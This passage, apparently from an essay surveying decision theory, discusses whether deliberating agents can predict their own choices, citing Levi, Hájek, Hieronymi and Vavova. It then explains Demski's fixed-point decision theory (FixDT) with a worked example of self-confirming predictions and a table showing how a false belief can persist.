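If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the agent thinks the box is full with probability 0.9, it must give one-boxing a probability of 0.89/0.98, or about 0.91. So a deliberating agent that can't have a probability for its own action can't have one for the contents of the box either. Levi concludes that such cases are not proper decision problems. An agent built on a logical inductor can't dismiss them so easily, because its inductor gives it both probabilities.

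In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the thesis altogether. He argues that if deliberation removed probabilities, gaps in people's beliefs would be common and would cause trouble for the usual formula for conditional probability and for much of decision theory. Rabinowicz also thinks self-predictions can be useful, for example because a person can spend less time on options they probably won't choose. This shortcut would make matters worse for an agent with a false belief about the $10, since the agent would give the least thought to the option it had misjudged.

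Prediction may have limits even without the betting argument. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't randomize. Garrabrant's program, which does the opposite of what it predicts it will do, is a narrower example, since an outsider who keeps the prediction secret may have no difficulty predicting it.

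### Being certain and still deciding

In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that people can be certain of what they will do and still have to decide to do it. She points to "happy cases", in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. For example, before working through the reasons for adopting a child, someone may trust a close friend who tells them they will decide to adopt. As they come to see those reasons, they do not need to give up the prediction.

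According to Hieronymi, a decision is pointless when it can't affect the outcome. A person with a 30 per cent chance of developing an untreatable illness is uncertain about the outcome but has nothing to decide. In a happy case, the outcome is certain because the person will decide on it. She compares this to settling whether two times two is four, which people can do without imagining in detail that it isn't.

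If she is right, an agent that is certain it will take the $10 doesn't need to create doubt by acting at random. But the agents in this literature choose by comparing expectations, so they need a value for the $5 even if they are certain they won't take it. The agent stuck on the $5 would also consider itself a happy case, because it predicts that it will take the $5 and expects the $5 to be better. It can't learn from the agreement between its prediction and its reasons that the reasons are false.

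In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova responds to Hájek with cases in which people doubt their own resolve. Someone who has kept 30 per cent of their exercise resolutions is deciding whether to train for a marathon. Someone else has a 30 per cent chance of getting a marathon place by lottery. The odds are the same, but the first runner can control whether they give up training, while the second can't control the lottery. Vavova thinks the first runner is wrong to treat their odds like lottery odds, although those odds can still help with planning.

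Wyeth's swimmer seems to make this mistake when it stays ashore because it might choose to sink. But his robot should treat its behaviour in radioactive rooms as something it can't control. An agent can tell these situations apart only if it knows which of its future actions will follow from its plans, and it may not be able to learn this without trying.

### Choosing among beliefs that make themselves true

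*On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that if an agent is part of the world it models and predicts its own thinking well enough, predicting a decision may be the same as making it. In 2023, Demski described a decision rule based on this idea, fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which he credits largely to Garrabrant and Eisenstat.

A FixDT agent doesn't start with a fixed set of probabilities. Its beliefs are a function b that takes any probabilities p the agent might adopt and returns what it thinks would then be true. The agent has to adopt probabilities that confirm themselves, so that

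b(p) = p.

If several sets of probabilities meet this condition, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility. Demski requires b to be continuous, which guarantees that at least one such set exists.

For example, suppose a robot's motor turns on when the robot is confident that it will and stays off when the robot is confident that it won't. Either belief makes itself true, so the robot turns the motor on by coming to believe that it will turn on. The theory has no separate category of actions; an action is anything in the world that responds to the agent's probabilities.

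An agent using FixDT can choose between the two bills without exploring or dividing by zero. It compares a set of probabilities in which it is certain to take the $5 with another in which it is certain to take the $10, and adopts the better one. It therefore doesn't have to work out what would happen if it took the $10 while being certain that it will take the $5.

But the agent still has to learn which predictions are self-confirming. To illustrate the difficulty, let p be the predicted probability of taking the $10, and suppose the agent's hardware makes it take the $10 with probability 3p² − 2p³. The self-confirming predictions are then 0, 1/2 and 1. Now suppose the agent divides its weight between the truth and a false belief of a kind Demski describes. The false belief always pulls the prediction halfway towards the worse outcome, which here means replacing p with p/2.

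| Weight on the false belief | Predictions that seem to confirm themselves | Prediction adopted | How often the agent really takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.50, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.56, 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the agent takes the $10 more often than it predicted. The false belief implied an even lower figure, so it loses weight and the agent's predictions improve. In the last row, the false belief leaves the agent with only one prediction, that it will take the $5. Once the agent adopts this prediction, the true belief implies it too, and it comes true. The false belief therefore keeps its weight, just as Garrabrant's rich trader kept its money, a similarity Demski points out.

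Exploration is also harder to add to FixDT. To test whether a prediction of 1 confirms itself, the agent in the last row would have to adopt a prediction it believes is false, which the theory forbids. A commenter suggested that it could work towards such a prediction by testing nearby ones and revising its beliefs, but this agent has no other predictions to test. The same commenter compared the problem to never finding out whether doing a handstand with a burning banknote under a full moon would create utopia. Demski agreed that the comparison holds if the agent would never try the handstand, and said such difficulties may be unavoidable.

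Learning also depends on how the world responds to predictions close to one that confirms itself. In the example, the hardware pushes predictions near 1 closer to 1, so beliefs that favour 1 gain weight. It pushes predictions near 1/2 further away, so the agent can't reliably learn that 1/2 confirms itself. If a motor's wiring reversed this pattern, the agent could learn to leave the motor's behaviour to chance but not to control it.

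Demski considers correcting this by biasing predictions towards success, an idea from active inference, a theory of the brain. He imagines a news network whose reports influence bank runs. There are about 5 per cent more runs than it forecasts, so it has to keep raising its forecasts to stay honest, and the runs increase with them. The network could cut its forecasts by 10 per cent, but its viewers could add the 10 per cent back, and the figures would no longer be honest probabilities. One could instead build the bias into the motor, but the motor would then be making part of the decision.

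His argument that FixDT can't learn everything it needs is informal, and he accepts that someone may find a way around it. He thinks the auctions of Oesterheld and colleagues may be the best remedy known for untested beliefs about actions, but he has no specific proposal for combining them with FixDT. Those auctions don't rely on random actions, but the agent still has to test hypotheses by acting on them.
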